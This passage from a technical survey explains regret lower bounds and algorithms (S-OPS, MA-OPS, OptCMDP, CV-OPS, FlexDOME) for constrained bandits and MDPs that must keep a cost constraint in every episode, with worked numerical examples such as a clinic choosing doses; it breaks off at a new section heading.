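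The size of ε is a compromise. If ε were ten times smaller, the forced probability would fall to about 0.12% and the regret to about 6. If it were ten times larger, the forced probability would rise to 11%, but the total divergence could reach about 3 (the bound in step 3 would be 6.25), so Pinsker's inequality would give no useful bound. A learner could then tell which problem it was in and stop mixing in problem B.

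The table gives the regret from step 5 for other values of ρ and T.

| ρ | Forced probability, T = 10,000 | Regret | Forced probability, T = 1,000,000 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.2% | 62 | 0.12% | 624 |
| 0.05 | 2.4% | 122 | 0.25% | 1,247 |
| 0.01 | 11.1% | 556 | 1.2% | 6,173 |

With a hundred times as many rounds, the forced probability falls to about a tenth and the total regret grows about tenfold. Dividing ρ by ten multiplies both by nearly ten, because each play of the safest action then offsets much less excess cost.

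This pair of problems can't yield a much larger bound. A learner that plays the safest action with probability ε/(ε + ρ), and the zero-loss action otherwise, is safe in both problems and has a regret of exactly 61.7 in problem B for T = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1. A real learner would have more regret because it would also have to guard against possible excesses other than ε.

### What the learner does not know

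The losses in this construction are constant and the same in both problems. A learner that knew them from the start would still have regret √T/ρ under the constraint. Without the constraint, it would play the zero-loss action and have no regret. The regret here therefore comes entirely from not knowing one cost, unlike the unconstrained rate √(KT), which comes from not knowing the rewards.

The bound also holds for learners that face only random losses, because constant losses are a special case of random ones. Adversarial losses therefore don't cause the bound, even though Zuo and Stradi's algorithms are built to handle them.

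The proof still works if the learner knows the average costs of the baseline and the safest action, and even if it knows that it must be in problem A or problem B. The only thing it doesn't know is whether one action costs 0.50000 or 0.50125. The baseline margin d doesn't appear in this half of the theorem because the proof lets the learner use the safest action without incurring regret to find it.

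*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) gives an earlier version of the argument with only two actions, the zero-loss action and the safest one. That version also covers learners that may violate the constraint slightly. With two actions, the natural baseline is the safest action, so d equals ρ. Zuo and Stradi added the third action to set the two margins separately.

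The pair is a bad case partly because both alternatives have a loss of 1/2. If their loss were 0.05, the same forced mixing would cause regret of about 6 instead of 62. The other reason is that the average cost of the zero-loss action in problem B is exactly at the threshold. If it were 0.45, the learner could eventually prove the action safe and stop mixing.

However, the best feasible policy has no slack whenever the constraint lowers the reward that a learner can reach, because a policy with slack could shift a little further towards the unconstrained optimum and do better. The clinic's lottery between the high and the low dose is an example. The loss per round then depends on how much reward the learner would lose if the threshold were slightly lower. This rate is 2.3 recoveries per unit of cost in the clinic and 5 in problem B with ρ = 0.1.

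### A mixing rule that keeps every episode safe

The lower bound implies that every learner must mix in a safe policy often enough to cover its uncertainty. The best algorithms do this deliberately, and no more often than they need to. The simplest to describe is Safe Optimistic Policy Search (S-OPS), which Stradi and colleagues designed for CMDPs with unknown transition probabilities and adversarial losses. It starts with a baseline and upper limits βᵢ on the baseline's expected costs, all below the thresholds αᵢ. Before each episode, it takes three steps.

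1. It picks a candidate policy. For this it assumes that every cost is at the low end of its confidence interval, and considers all policies that would then be feasible under some plausible transition probabilities. Among these, it moves gradually towards policies with low observed losses. As long as the confidence intervals are correct, every truly feasible policy is in this set, so S-OPS never rules out the best one. But the candidate itself may be infeasible.
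2. It works out an upper limit wᵢ on the candidate's expected cost. Now it assumes that every cost is at the high end of its interval, and that the candidate reaches each state with the highest plausible probability. These probabilities can add up to more than is possible, so S-OPS caps wᵢ at H, the number of steps and therefore the largest possible cost of an episode.
3. If every wᵢ is within its threshold, it plays the candidate. Otherwise it plays the baseline with probability

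λ = max (wᵢ − αᵢ)/(wᵢ − βᵢ), over all i with wᵢ > αᵢ,

and the candidate with probability 1 − λ.

For each constraint, the expected cost of this lottery is at most

λβᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ = wᵢ − λ(wᵢ − βᵢ) ≤ αᵢ.

The inequality holds because λ is at least (wᵢ − αᵢ)/(wᵢ − βᵢ). Since λ is the maximum over the constraints, the most demanding one determines it and the others hold as well. The argument requires only a correct upper limit on the candidate's cost, so every episode is safe whenever all the confidence intervals are correct, which happens with high probability.

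S-OPS randomly picks one of two policies at the start of the episode and follows it to the end, so its expected cost is a weighted average of the two policies' costs. If it picked again at every step, it could reach states that neither policy reaches on its own, and the average would no longer be a valid limit on the expected cost.

Suppose the clinic uses this rule for a new dose. As before, the upper limit w on the cost starts at 1, but now it falls as results come in. The table shows how often the clinic has to give the baseline dose, for each choice of baseline.

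| Upper limit w on the new dose's cost | λ with the standard dose (slack 0.05) | λ with the low dose (slack 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 91% | 71% |
| 0.60 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.52 | 29% | 9% |
| 0.50 or less | 0% | 0% |

The rule is easier to read as a ratio. With one constraint, the learner plays the baseline

λ/(1 − λ) = (w − α)/(α − β)

times, on average, for each time it plays the candidate. This is the candidate's possible excess divided by the baseline's slack. At w = 0.60, the clinic gives two patients the standard dose for every patient on the new one. With the low dose as its baseline, one baseline patient covers two on the new dose. Dividing the slack by four always multiplies this ratio by four.

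### How the bound for S-OPS fell from 1/d² to 1/d

Running the baseline for an episode adds at most H to the loss, so the regret from mixing is at most H times the sum of λ over all episodes. Bounding this sum requires relating λ to the learner's uncertainty, which shrinks over time.

Uncertainty about the candidate shrinks only when the learner plays it. Let e be the largest excess wᵢ − αᵢ in an episode. The sum of e over all episodes is hard to bound, because e may stay large through a long run of baseline episodes. The sum of (1 − λ)e is easier to bound, because it weights each excess by the probability that the learner plays the candidate and so reduces the uncertainty behind that excess. This uncertainty shrinks like 1/√n over n visits, so the weighted sum is again of order √T.

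The proof therefore needs a bound on λ that contains the factor 1 − λ. Stradi and colleagues began by replacing the denominator wᵢ − βᵢ with the smaller αᵢ − βᵢ, which gives λ ≤ e/d. That has no factor 1 − λ, so they brought it in by a worst-case argument. S-OPS always plays the candidate with probability at least d/H, so H(1 − λ)/d is at least 1, and multiplying by it keeps the inequality true:

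λ ≤ H(1 − λ)e/d².

This is how the second factor of 1/d entered. But the mixing rule already contains the factor they needed. Rearranged for the constraint that determines λ, it reads

λ(αᵢ − βᵢ) = (1 − λ)(wᵢ − αᵢ),

and since αᵢ − βᵢ is at least d, it follows that λ ≤ (1 − λ)e/d. This is the step that Zuo and Stradi use. For the clinic with the standard dose and w = 0.60, the true λ is 2/3. The new inequality gives exactly 2/3, while the old one gives 13.3, which says nothing about a probability.

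With S counting each state separately for every step at which it can occur, and up to logarithmic factors, the regret bound for S-OPS is now of order

H²S√(AT)/d + HS³A/d.

The earlier bound was H³S√(AT)/d² for d below 1. With a single step and d = 0.05, the factor in front of √T falls from 400 to 20. The mixing rule is the same in both papers, so the improvement comes from the analysis. The new proof requires only upper limits on the baseline's costs, whereas Stradi and colleagues assumed the learner knew those costs exactly. The second term doesn't grow with T, apart from logarithms, because it comes from squared uncertainties. These shrink like 1/n, so their sum grows only logarithmically.

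Besides the baseline episodes, learning the losses is a second source of 1/d, because S-OPS observes few of the candidate's losses while it plays the baseline. To correct for this, it divides each observed loss by an upper limit on the probability of observing it, plus a small constant that keeps the estimate from becoming too large. These estimates fluctuate more when observations are rarer. The probability of playing the candidate is at least d/H, so this increase is at most a factor of H/d, and it adds another term of order √T/d to the regret bound. The lower bound has no such term because its learner may know the losses, but the term doesn't change the rate.

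Zuo and Stradi credit the weighting by execution probability to *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (Bollini, Genalti and colleagues, 2026). That paper covers bandits with random rewards and also requires that two runs of the algorithm on the same problem make the same decisions with high probability. The learner starts from the strategy with the largest slack, so d equals ρ, and uses the same kind of rule to mix that strategy in.

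Bollini and colleagues introduce the factor 1 − λ by splitting the rounds. Where λ is at most 1/2, 1 − λ is at least 1/2, so inserting it increases the regret bound by at most a factor of 2. They count the rounds with a larger λ separately and show that their number doesn't grow with T, apart from logarithms. This gives a leading term of order √T/ρ, so the lower bound's dependence on T and ρ is also achievable with random rewards. However, the separate count adds a term of order 1/ρ⁶, which is a million for ρ = 0.1, and their proof multiplies this term by 1,610 for each arm. The identity that Zuo and Stradi use makes the split unnecessary.

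### How far apart the two bounds are

If the learner's baseline is the policy with the largest slack, the regret bound for S-OPS is of order √T/ρ. This matches the lower bound up to logarithms and factors in the numbers of states, actions and steps, though the values of the two bounds can still differ greatly.

This example returns to problem B, with d = ρ = 0.1, T = 10,000 and δ = 5%, and assumes that S-OPS has already settled on the zero-loss action as its candidate. In Zuo and Stradi's version, the confidence interval after n plays extends about 8.2/√n to either side of the estimate. If the estimate is close to 1/2, the learner needs five baseline rounds for each further play while the interval's upper limit is capped at 1, and about 82/√n after that. In total, it spends roughly 7,200 of the 10,000 rounds on the baseline and has a regret of about 3,600. The lower bound is 62, and a learner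 that never left the baseline would have a regret of 5,000.

Most of this difference comes from the width of the intervals, which must hold for all actions and rounds at once. With a half-width of two standard errors, or 1/√n, the same calculation gives a regret of about 900, but intervals that narrow are too unreliable for the safety guarantee.

The difference grows further when the baseline has less slack than ρ, because the bound for S-OPS then contains 1/d where the lower bound has 1/ρ. In the clinic, these values are 20 and 5. Zuo and Stradi's second algorithm, MA-OPS, removes this factor of ρ/d from the leading term by first searching for a baseline with more slack. The search adds a term of order 1/(dρ) to the bound.

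## How much does a baseline with little slack add?

If the baseline's slack d is small, the learner plays the baseline in most of its first rounds, even when some other policy has plenty of slack. The √T/ρ lower bound doesn't account for these rounds. Two other constructions show how much they add.

### A lower bound with 1/d²

Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, studied a bandit with a limit on each round's expected cost and one arm known to be safe. They gave an algorithm whose regret is of order √(KT)/d, up to logarithms. In their later and longer treatment, Pacchiano and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is a problem on which its regret is at least the larger of

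√((K − 1)T)/27 and (1 − r₀)/(21d²),

where r₀ is the baseline's average reward. The first quantity is the ordinary price of learning about K arms. The second comes from the constraint, and it applies once T is at least about 22/d². It contains 1 − r₀ because rewards are at most 1, so a learner loses little by playing a baseline whose reward is already close to 1.

The proof compares two problems with at least four arms. For a threshold of 0.5, d = 0.05 and r₀ = 0.3, they are:

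| Arm | Reward | Average cost in problem 1 | Average cost in problem 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| High arm | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Poor arm | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Uncertain arm | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Rewards and costs have normally distributed noise with variance 1. In problem 1 the best policy plays the baseline two thirds of the time and the high arm one third, for a reward of 0.533. In problem 2 the uncertain arm replaces the baseline in this mixture, and the reward rises to 0.733.

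With these numbers, the bound is 0.7/(21 × 0.0025), or about 13.3, and T must be at least 8,700. Suppose a learner always satisfies the constraint and has an expected regret of at most 13.3 on both problems.

1. In problem 1, a learner that gives the baseline less than half of the total probability has to get some of its slack from the poor arm. This loses at least 1/60 per round, or 145 over 8,700 rounds. The probability of this is therefore at most 13.3/145, or about 9%.
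2. In problem 2, giving the baseline half or more loses at least 0.15 per round, or about 1,305 in total. The probability of this is at most about 1%.
3. The event "at least half on the baseline" thus has a probability of at least 91% in problem 1 and at most 1% in problem 2. That requires a total divergence of at least 1/2 between the two problems (in fact considerably more).
4. Only plays of the uncertain arm help to tell the problems apart. Its two average costs differ by 3d = 0.15, so each play has a divergence of 0.15²/2 = 0.01125. The learner needs at least 44 such plays on average in problem 1.
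5. Each of them loses 0.4 in problem 1, because the high arm has the same cost and a reward of 1.0 instead of 0.6. The regret is at least 17.8, which contradicts the assumption that it was at most 13.3.

The printed proof gives the divergence per play as 2d², but for these distributions it is 9d²/2. The proof also includes only a third of the loss per play, which makes up for the first error, so the stated bound still holds.

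If d is of order 1/√T, then 1/d² is of order T. Pacchiano and colleagues conclude that regret must then grow linearly when r₀ is at most 1/2, which makes learning impossible in the minimax sense. The proven slope is small. At the shortest horizon the theorem allows, the bound is (1 − r₀)T/457, or about 15 for r₀ = 0.3 and 10,000 rounds. If d shrinks more slowly, like T^(−3/8), regret grows at least like T^(3/4). With 100 million rounds, d is 0.001 and 1/d² is a million, compared with 10,000 for √T.

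Their algorithm for bandits, Optimism-Pessimism Bandit (OPB), comes with an upper bound that also depends on r₀. In each round it uses a high estimate of every reward and a high estimate of every cost, and plays the policy that looks best among those that look safe. The high cost estimates may exclude the truly best policy. To make up for that, OPB widens its reward intervals by a factor of

1 + 2(1 − r₀)/d,

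and the regret bound is this factor times √(KT), up to logarithms. For the clinic's standard dose, with reward 0.4 and slack 0.05, the factor is 25. A baseline with the same slack and a reward of 0.9 would reduce it to 5.

OPB's guarantee assumes the learner knows the baseline's reward and cost. If the learner doesn't, Pacchiano and colleagues have it play the baseline until it has estimated both well enough. Up to a logarithm, this adds regret of order (1 − r₀)/d², the same order as the second part of the lower bound, as long as 1 − r₀ isn't much smaller than d.

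They left open whether the square in 1/d² is the best possible. No arm in their construction costs less than the baseline, so the margins d and ρ are equal, and the construction can't distinguish 1/d² from 1/ρ² or 1/(dρ).

### Two actions with swapped costs

Zuo and Stradi separate the margins with a second pair of problems, for baselines with d at most ρ/4. The threshold is again 1/2. The baseline has a loss of 1 in every episode and two other actions have no loss. One of these two is the safest action and the other is clearly unsafe, but the learner doesn't know which is which. With d = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.1:

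| Action | Loss | Average cost in problem 1 | Average cost in problem 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 1/2 − d = 0.4999 | 1/2 − d = 0.4999 |
| Action A | 0 | 1/2 − ρ = 0.4 | 1/2 + 2ρ = 0.7 |
| Action B | 0 | 1/2 + 2ρ = 0.7 | 1/2 − ρ = 0.4 |

A learner that knew which of the two problems it was in would play the safe zero-loss action in every episode and have zero regret. Until it knows, it needs a policy that is safe in both.

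1. Let p be the probability that a policy gives to A and B together. Add up the policy's expected costs in the two problems. The baseline contributes 1 − 2d for each unit of probability, and A and B each contribute (1/2 − ρ) + (1/2 + 2ρ) = 1 + ρ. The sum is therefore 1 − 2d + p(ρ + 2d).
2. A policy that is safe in both problems has a sum of at most 1, so p is at most 2d/(ρ + 2d). Here that is 0.2%, or one episode in 501.
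3. Each play of A or B has a divergence of at most 48ρ² between the problems, because its average cost differs by 3ρ. Baseline plays have none. An episode therefore yields at most 48ρ² × 2d/(ρ + 2d) on average, which is less than 96dρ.
4. Let n be 1/(768dρ), rounded up. Over the first n − 1 episodes, a learner that keeps to policies safe in both problems collects a total divergence of less than 1/8. By Pinsker's inequality, no event's probability then differs between the problems by more than 1/4.
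5. Consider the first policy that isn't safe in both problems. If it is unsafe in problem 1, the learner may choose it there with probability at most δ. If it is unsafe in problem 2, the learner may choose it *there* with probability at most δ, and so in problem 1 with probability at most δ + 1/4. The learner therefore keeps to policies safe in both for all n episodes of problem 1 with probability at least 3/4 − 2δ.
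6. Since d is at most ρ/4, p is never above 1/3. Each of the n episodes has an expected loss of at least 2/3, and the regret is at least 2n/3.

The comparison in step 5 stops when the learner first chooses a policy outside the common safe set, because such a policy could play A or B far more often and quickly reveal which problem the learner is in.

For d = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.1, n is 131 and the regret is at least 87. The factor 2/3 makes this bound loose, because with p at 0.2% the learner almost always plays the baseline, and its regret over these episodes is nearly 131.

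The argument also covers a learner that knows ρ and all the losses, and knows that it is in one of these two problems. It knows that one action has a slack of 0.1, but not which one. Its best strategy is to divide its trials evenly between A and B. Half of the trials then go to the safe action, whose slack offsets part of the other action's excess. If it tried only A, it would have to allow for an excess of 2ρ on every trial, so it could try A only about a quarter as often.

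### What the square was measuring

In the four-arm construction, the learner can try the uncertain arm in up to a third of all rounds. Its difficulty is that the arm's two possible costs are only 3d apart, so it needs of order 1/d² observations to tell them apart. In the swapped-cost problems the two possible costs are 3ρ apart and of order 1/ρ² observations would do, but the learner gets an observation only once in about ρ/(2d) episodes. The product of the two is

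1/ρ² × ρ/d = 1/(dρ).

When d = ρ, the waiting factor ρ/d is 1 and both lower bounds are of order 1/d². When ρ is larger than d, 1/(dρ) is smaller than 1/d². With d = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.1, for example, 1/(dρ) is 100,000 and 1/d² is 100 million. The order 1/d² is therefore correct only when no policy has more slack than the baseline. It is too high for other problems, because an algorithm exists whose start-up cost is of order 1/(dρ).

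If the margins are equal, the start-up term has no noticeable effect on the total. Both theorems require T to be at least of order 1/d², which makes √T/ρ at least of that order too. In the earlier example with 100 million rounds and d = ρ = 0.001, 1/d² is 1 million and √T/ρ is 10 million. A small baseline margin adds noticeably to regret only if ρ is much larger than d.

### How long the start-up term dominates

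In order of magnitude, 1/(dρ) is larger than √T/ρ until T reaches 1/d², whatever ρ is. For d = 0.0001, that is 100 million episodes. The next table shows both terms for a million episodes and ρ = 0.1, without constants or logarithms. The last column shows the order of the bound for S-OPS, which keeps the original baseline throughout.

| Baseline margin d | 1/(dρ) | √T/ρ | √T/d |
|---|---|---|---|
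| 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

With one-step episodes and losses between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed the number of episodes, so a bound of a million or more is uninformative here. The S-OPS bound reaches a million at d = 0.001, while the start-up term reaches it only at d = 0.00001.

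With the constants from the proofs included, the lower bounds are √T/(32ρ) for the first pair of problems and 1/(1152dρ), the start-up term, for the second. They are equal at T = 1/(1296d²), which for d = 0.0001 is about 77,000 episodes, not the 100 million that the orders alone give. Zuo and Stradi's theorem covers this example only from T = 1/(dρ) = 100,000 episodes onwards, and at that point the first bound is 99 and the second is 87. So in this example the start-up term is never the larger bound where the theorem applies.

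The second constant is probably the looser of the two. The learner tries A or B with probability 0.2% in each episode, so after 131 episodes there is about a 77% chance that it has tried neither. A learner needs roughly 24 trials to be 99% sure whether an action's cost is 0.4 or 0.7. At one trial in 501 episodes, that takes about 12,000 episodes, some 90 times the 131 that the proof shows are necessary. The orders show how the bound changes with d and ρ, but the number of episodes at which one term overtakes the other remains uncertain by a large factor.

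### How MA-OPS finds a better baseline

Zuo and Stradi's Margin-Adaptive Optimistic Policy Search (MA-OPS) satisfies the constraint even while it searches for a baseline with more slack. It doesn't take ρ as an input, so it must determine when it has found enough slack.

MA-OPS keeps confidence intervals for the costs and the transition probabilities, and repeats the following steps.

1. It assumes that every cost is at the low end of its interval and looks for the policy with the most slack under any plausible transition probabilities. This policy is the candidate, and its apparent slack is an optimistic estimate of ρ. As long as the intervals are correct, the estimate is never below the true ρ.
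2. If d is at least half of this estimate, the original baseline is good enough and the search ends.
3. Otherwise it evaluates the candidate again with every cost at the high end of its interval and the least favourable plausible transition probabilities. The result is a slack that the candidate certainly has, if the intervals are correct. If this is at least half of the optimistic estimate, the candidate becomes the new baseline and the search ends.
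4. If neither test succeeds, it mixes the candidate with the original baseline, using the same rule as S-OPS. It keeps the same candidate until it has played it for one episode, then updates the intervals and starts again.

Whichever test ends the search, the chosen baseline has a known slack of at least ρ/2. MA-OPS then runs S-OPS with this baseline for the remaining episodes, starting with fresh estimates. If the first step underestimated ρ, the search could stop at a policy with far too little slack.

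The search must end once the gap between the optimistic and the certain slack is at most ρ/2. After n trials of candidates, this gap is on average of order 1/√n, so the search takes on the order of 1/ρ² trials. Between trials, MA-OPS plays the original baseline for an average number of episodes equal to the candidate's possible excess divided by d.

That excess is at most the gap. Summing 1/√n over 1/ρ² trials gives about 2/ρ, and dividing by d gives a total of order 1/(dρ) baseline episodes. A cruder count, which assumes the longest possible wait, of order 1/d, for every trial, gives 1/(dρ²). For d = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.1, the sharper count is on the order of 100,000 episodes instead of a million, and there are only about 100 trials.

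In the clinic, the standard dose has a slack of 0.05, and the low dose has a slack of 0.20. Suppose the search considers only the low dose and uses intervals that extend two standard errors (at most 1/√n) on either side of the estimate. For simplicity, assume that every estimate equals the dose's true cost of 0.30.

- The upper limit on the low dose's cost stays above 0.50 until the clinic has given it to 25 patients. Up to then, the mixing rule requires about 77 patients on the standard dose.
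- From then on the low dose is certainly safe, and the clinic can give it to everyone.
- The search ends after 225 patients on the low dose. The half-width is then 0.067, so the certain slack is 0.133 and the optimistic estimate is 0.267, exactly twice as much.

MA-OPS ignores rewards while it searches, and the search loses about 125 recoveries compared with the best feasible policy, most of them because the low dose relieves few patients. In return, the clinic can later cover possible excess cost with fewer lost recoveries. Covering one unit of excess with the standard dose takes 1/0.05 = 20 patients and loses 5.3 recoveries. With the low dose, it takes 7.5 patients and loses 3.5 recoveries, even though the loss per patient is larger. The formal guarantee needs wider intervals, and the number of trials grows with the square of their width.

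MA-OPS stops at half of ρ because more precision would take much longer. Guaranteeing 90% of ρ would require shrinking the gap to a tenth of ρ, which takes about 25 times as many trials, but it would reduce the later regret by less than a factor of two.

With high probability MA-OPS keeps the constraint in every episode and has a regret of order

√T/ρ + 1/(dρ),

up to logarithms and factors in the numbers of states, actions and steps. The second term doesn't grow with T at all. Together with the lower bound, this settles how the best possible worst-case regret depends on T, d and ρ. In Zuo and Stradi's comparison, the best earlier bounds for CMDPs with random losses and no violation are of order √T/d + 1/d². Both of those terms are larger when d is much smaller than ρ. For d = 0.0001, ρ = 0.1 and 100 million episodes, √T/d is 100 million, no better than never learning, while the two terms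 for MA-OPS add up to 200,000.

### When the slack goes to zero

For a fixed number of episodes, a small enough d makes regret linear. Zuo and Stradi state their theorem for T of at least 1/(dρ), but the argument with swapped costs also works for shorter runs. If T is at most 1/(768dρ), the learner very probably uses only policies that are safe in both problems throughout the run, and its regret is at least 2T/3. With ρ = 0.1 and d = 10⁻⁹, this holds for up to 13 million episodes. At d = 0, only the baseline is safe in both problems, and the regret is T. For any positive d, the start-up regret is finite, so its average per episode goes to zero as the run gets longer.

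Since d depends on the known upper limit on the baseline's cost, it can also be small when the baseline is good but poorly known. Suppose the clinic knew only that the standard dose causes headaches in at most 49.99% of patients, when the true figure is 45%. Then d would be 0.0001, and with ρ = 0.20 the start-up term would be of order 50,000. Giving 1,600 patients the standard dose would, as before, establish a slack of about 0.025 and lower the start-up term to order 200. This remedy doesn't work in the swapped-cost problems, because there the baseline's cost is exactly at the known limit and more data can't establish any further slack.

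## What does a small allowance of violation buy?

A learner that may exceed the threshold by a small total amount can skip most of the start-up phase it would otherwise need when the baseline has little slack. But the √T/ρ term shrinks noticeably only when the allowed violation is of order √T.

### Skipping the start-up phase

When d = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.1 in the two problems with swapped costs, a learner that satisfies the constraint in every episode needs about 12,000 episodes to collect the roughly 24 trials that show which of actions A and B is safe. It loses almost 1 in each of those episodes.

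If the learner instead picks A or B by coin toss in each episode, its expected cost is (0.4 + 0.7)/2 = 0.55 in both problems, so each episode adds 0.05 to the violation. After 24 episodes the learner is 99% sure which action is safe. By then its violation is 1.2, and its regret is zero instead of about 12,000 because neither action has a loss. If it then settles on the wrong action, it adds 0.2 to the violation per episode until further observations correct the mistake.

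For other margins, the coin toss exceeds the threshold by ρ/2 and the learner needs on the order of 1/ρ² trials, so the total violation is of order 1/ρ. This total doesn't depend on d, because the learner never plays the baseline.

### Paying off the √T/ρ term

The √T/ρ bound comes from a pair of problems, A and B. The zero-loss action has cost 1/2 + ε in A and 1/2 in B, where ε = 1/(8√T). Let pₜ be the probability that the learner assigns to the two higher-cost actions in round t.

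1. Neither of those actions has a slack above ρ, so in problem A the expected cost in round t exceeds the threshold by at least ε − pₜ(ε + ρ).
2. If the total violation is at most V, these excesses add up to at most V. The values of pₜ therefore add up to at least (Tε − V)/(ε + ρ).
3. The data hardly distinguish the two problems, so the learner very probably moves as much weight in problem B, where each unit costs 1/2. Its regret there is at least (Tε − V)/(2(ε + ρ)).

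Since Tε = √T/8, a violation budget of √T/16 halves the lower bound on regret, and a budget of √T/8 removes it. For T = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, the bound falls from 62 to 31 at V = 6.25 and to zero at V = 12.5. Each unit of violation allowed lowers the bound by about 5, or 44 if ρ is 0.01.

Only the order of the budget, √T, is meaningful, because the figure of 12.5 is specific to this ε. With an ε four times as large, Tε is 50, and the probability of any event differs between the two problems by at most about 1/2. A learner that keeps its violation below 12.5 in problem A with probability 1 − δ then still has regret of at least 179 in problem B, with probability at least 1/2 − δ.

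Stradi and colleagues published an asymptotic form of this trade-off for their two-action version of the problems. If an algorithm's violation in problem A is of smaller order than √T with high probability, its regret in problem B is at least √(2T)/(32ρ) with probability close to 3/4. For T = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, this lower bound is about 44.

Two steps in the printed proof need repair. First, the proof turns the limit on total violation into a limit on every round, which doesn't follow, because a learner could use up its whole allowance in a few rounds. The bound on the sum from step 2 above is enough for the argument. Second, the proof takes the divergence per play as ε² when it is about 2ε², so the probability should be about 0.65 instead of 0.75. The order of the bound stays the same.

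A violation of smaller order than √T can still exceed √T/8 at every realistic number of rounds. A violation of T^0.49, for instance, drops below √T/8 only after about 10⁹⁰ rounds.

### Regret that doesn't depend on ρ

If a violation of order √T is acceptable, the factor 1/ρ disappears. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) proved this for random rewards and costs in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. Their algorithm, OptCMDP, picks the policy that looks best under the same low cost estimates that S-OPS uses to pick its candidate, but plays it without mixing in a baseline. That policy can exceed the threshold only by about the width of the confidence intervals. These widths add up to order √T, so regret and violation are both of that order.

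OptCMDP solves a large linear program in every episode. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* reached the same rates with a more efficient method.

For adversarial losses, Stradi and colleagues propose SV-OPS, a version of S-OPS that plays the candidate policy directly, without the baseline. In problem B with T = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, S-OPS has a regret of about 3,600, whereas SV-OPS stays with the zero-loss action once it has settled on it and has no further regret. In problem A, the same behaviour leads to a violation of at most 12.5.

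That is a favourable case for SV-OPS. After n plays of an action, its confidence interval extends more than 7/√n to either side of the estimate. If the zero-loss action had a cost of 0.57, the interval would still reach below 1/2 after 10,000 plays, and the violation could come to about 700.

No algorithm can improve the order of this violation while keeping its regret independent of ρ. Rearranging the inequality in step 3 gives V ≥ Tε − 2(ε + ρ)R, where R is the regret in problem B. Suppose a learner's regret is at most √T for every ρ. With T = 10,000 and ρ = 0.01, its violation in problem A can then be at least 10.25, compared with 12.5 for a learner that ignores the constraint.

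### Violation that stops growing

Some algorithms keep total violation below a limit that doesn't grow with T, without a baseline. A policy with positive slack must exist, but the algorithms don't have to be given one.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, assume the learner knows that some policy has slack s. Their algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, plays the policy with the highest estimated reward after subtracting a penalty for each unit of cost. The penalty per unit rises when the estimated cost exceeds a tightened threshold and falls otherwise. The tightening shrinks roughly like 1/√t.

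The regret is of order √T/s and the violation is of order 1/s², ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the CMDP. The constants are large enough that, with one state, one step, three actions, s = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the tightening stays above s/2 for about 670,000 episodes.

Liu and colleagues measure violation in the weak sense, where safe episodes offset unsafe ones. This makes a small total much easier to reach, because the proof only has to show that the total tightening outweighs the total error. When only positive excesses count, the tightening has to outweigh the error in nearly every episode.

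Offsetting doesn't weaken the lower bound, though. Step 2 uses only the sum of the excesses, so it also holds for a net total. A learner whose net violation stays bounded still has regret of order √T/ρ on some problem.

Constant Violation Optimistic Policy Search (CV-OPS), by Stradi and colleagues, keeps total violation bounded even when safe episodes do not offset unsafe ones, and it does not need to know the slack in advance. It first runs two learning algorithms side by side. One chooses policies that lower a weighted sum of the excess costs, while the other shifts the weights towards the constraint with the highest excess cost so far. This search ends when the accumulated slack is clearly larger than estimation error could explain. A random choice among the policies played so far then serves as the baseline. With high probability, the baseline's certified slack is between ρ/2 and ρ, and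 S-OPS can then use it to continue learning without further violation.

Stradi and colleagues bound the length of the search, and with it the violation, by a constant times 1/ρ⁴. Over t episodes, the slack grows like ρt and the errors grow like √(t ln t). The fourth power appears because the proof crudely replaces the error term with the larger t^(3/4). Without that replacement, the same inequality gives a bound of order 1/ρ², up to a logarithmic factor. For ρ = 0.1, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to 100, ignoring constants and the logarithm.

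For ρ below 1, CV-OPS has a regret bound of order √T/ρ² + 1/ρ⁴. The √T/ρ² term comes from the older analysis of S-OPS. Zuo and Stradi's analysis should reduce that term to √T/ρ, because it requires only upper limits on the baseline's costs, which the search supplies. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same two-phase design for problems with several objectives, and again every policy after the estimation phase is safe with high probability.

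*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) returns to Lagrange multipliers and a tightened threshold, but counts only positive excesses, so safe episodes can't offset violations. Its algorithm, FlexDOME, keeps total violation over T episodes constant up to logarithmic factors, and its regret is of order T^(5/6). For a million episodes, T^(5/6) is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

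The exponent comes from the method's slow convergence. Its error in episode t shrinks only like t^(−1/6), so the tightening can shrink no faster. Tightening by x lowers reward by up to order x/ρ, and the sum of t^(−1/6) over T episodes is of order T^(5/6). Zuo and colleagues show that this is the best balance within their method, but their result does not rule out a better method.

Here too, "near-constant" describes how fast violation grows, not how large it is. Ignoring constants, a tightening of t^(−1/6) stays above 0.05 for 64 million episodes. If ρ is 0.1, the proof gives no useful bound on violation until then. FlexDOME had almost no violation in experiments on random CMDPs with 20 states, five actions and five steps, but Zuo and colleagues had multiplied the tightening by 10⁻⁵ because the theoretical value was too cautious.

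In return for its higher regret, FlexDOME guarantees that its latest policy is good, not just the average over all policies so far. Zuo and colleagues also stress that good episodes don't offset bad ones in their regret figure. With random rewards, this makes little difference to CV-OPS, because every policy it plays after its search is feasible and so can't beat the best feasible policy. Only the search episodes could offset bad ones, and their number is bounded.

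### When an adversary sets the costs

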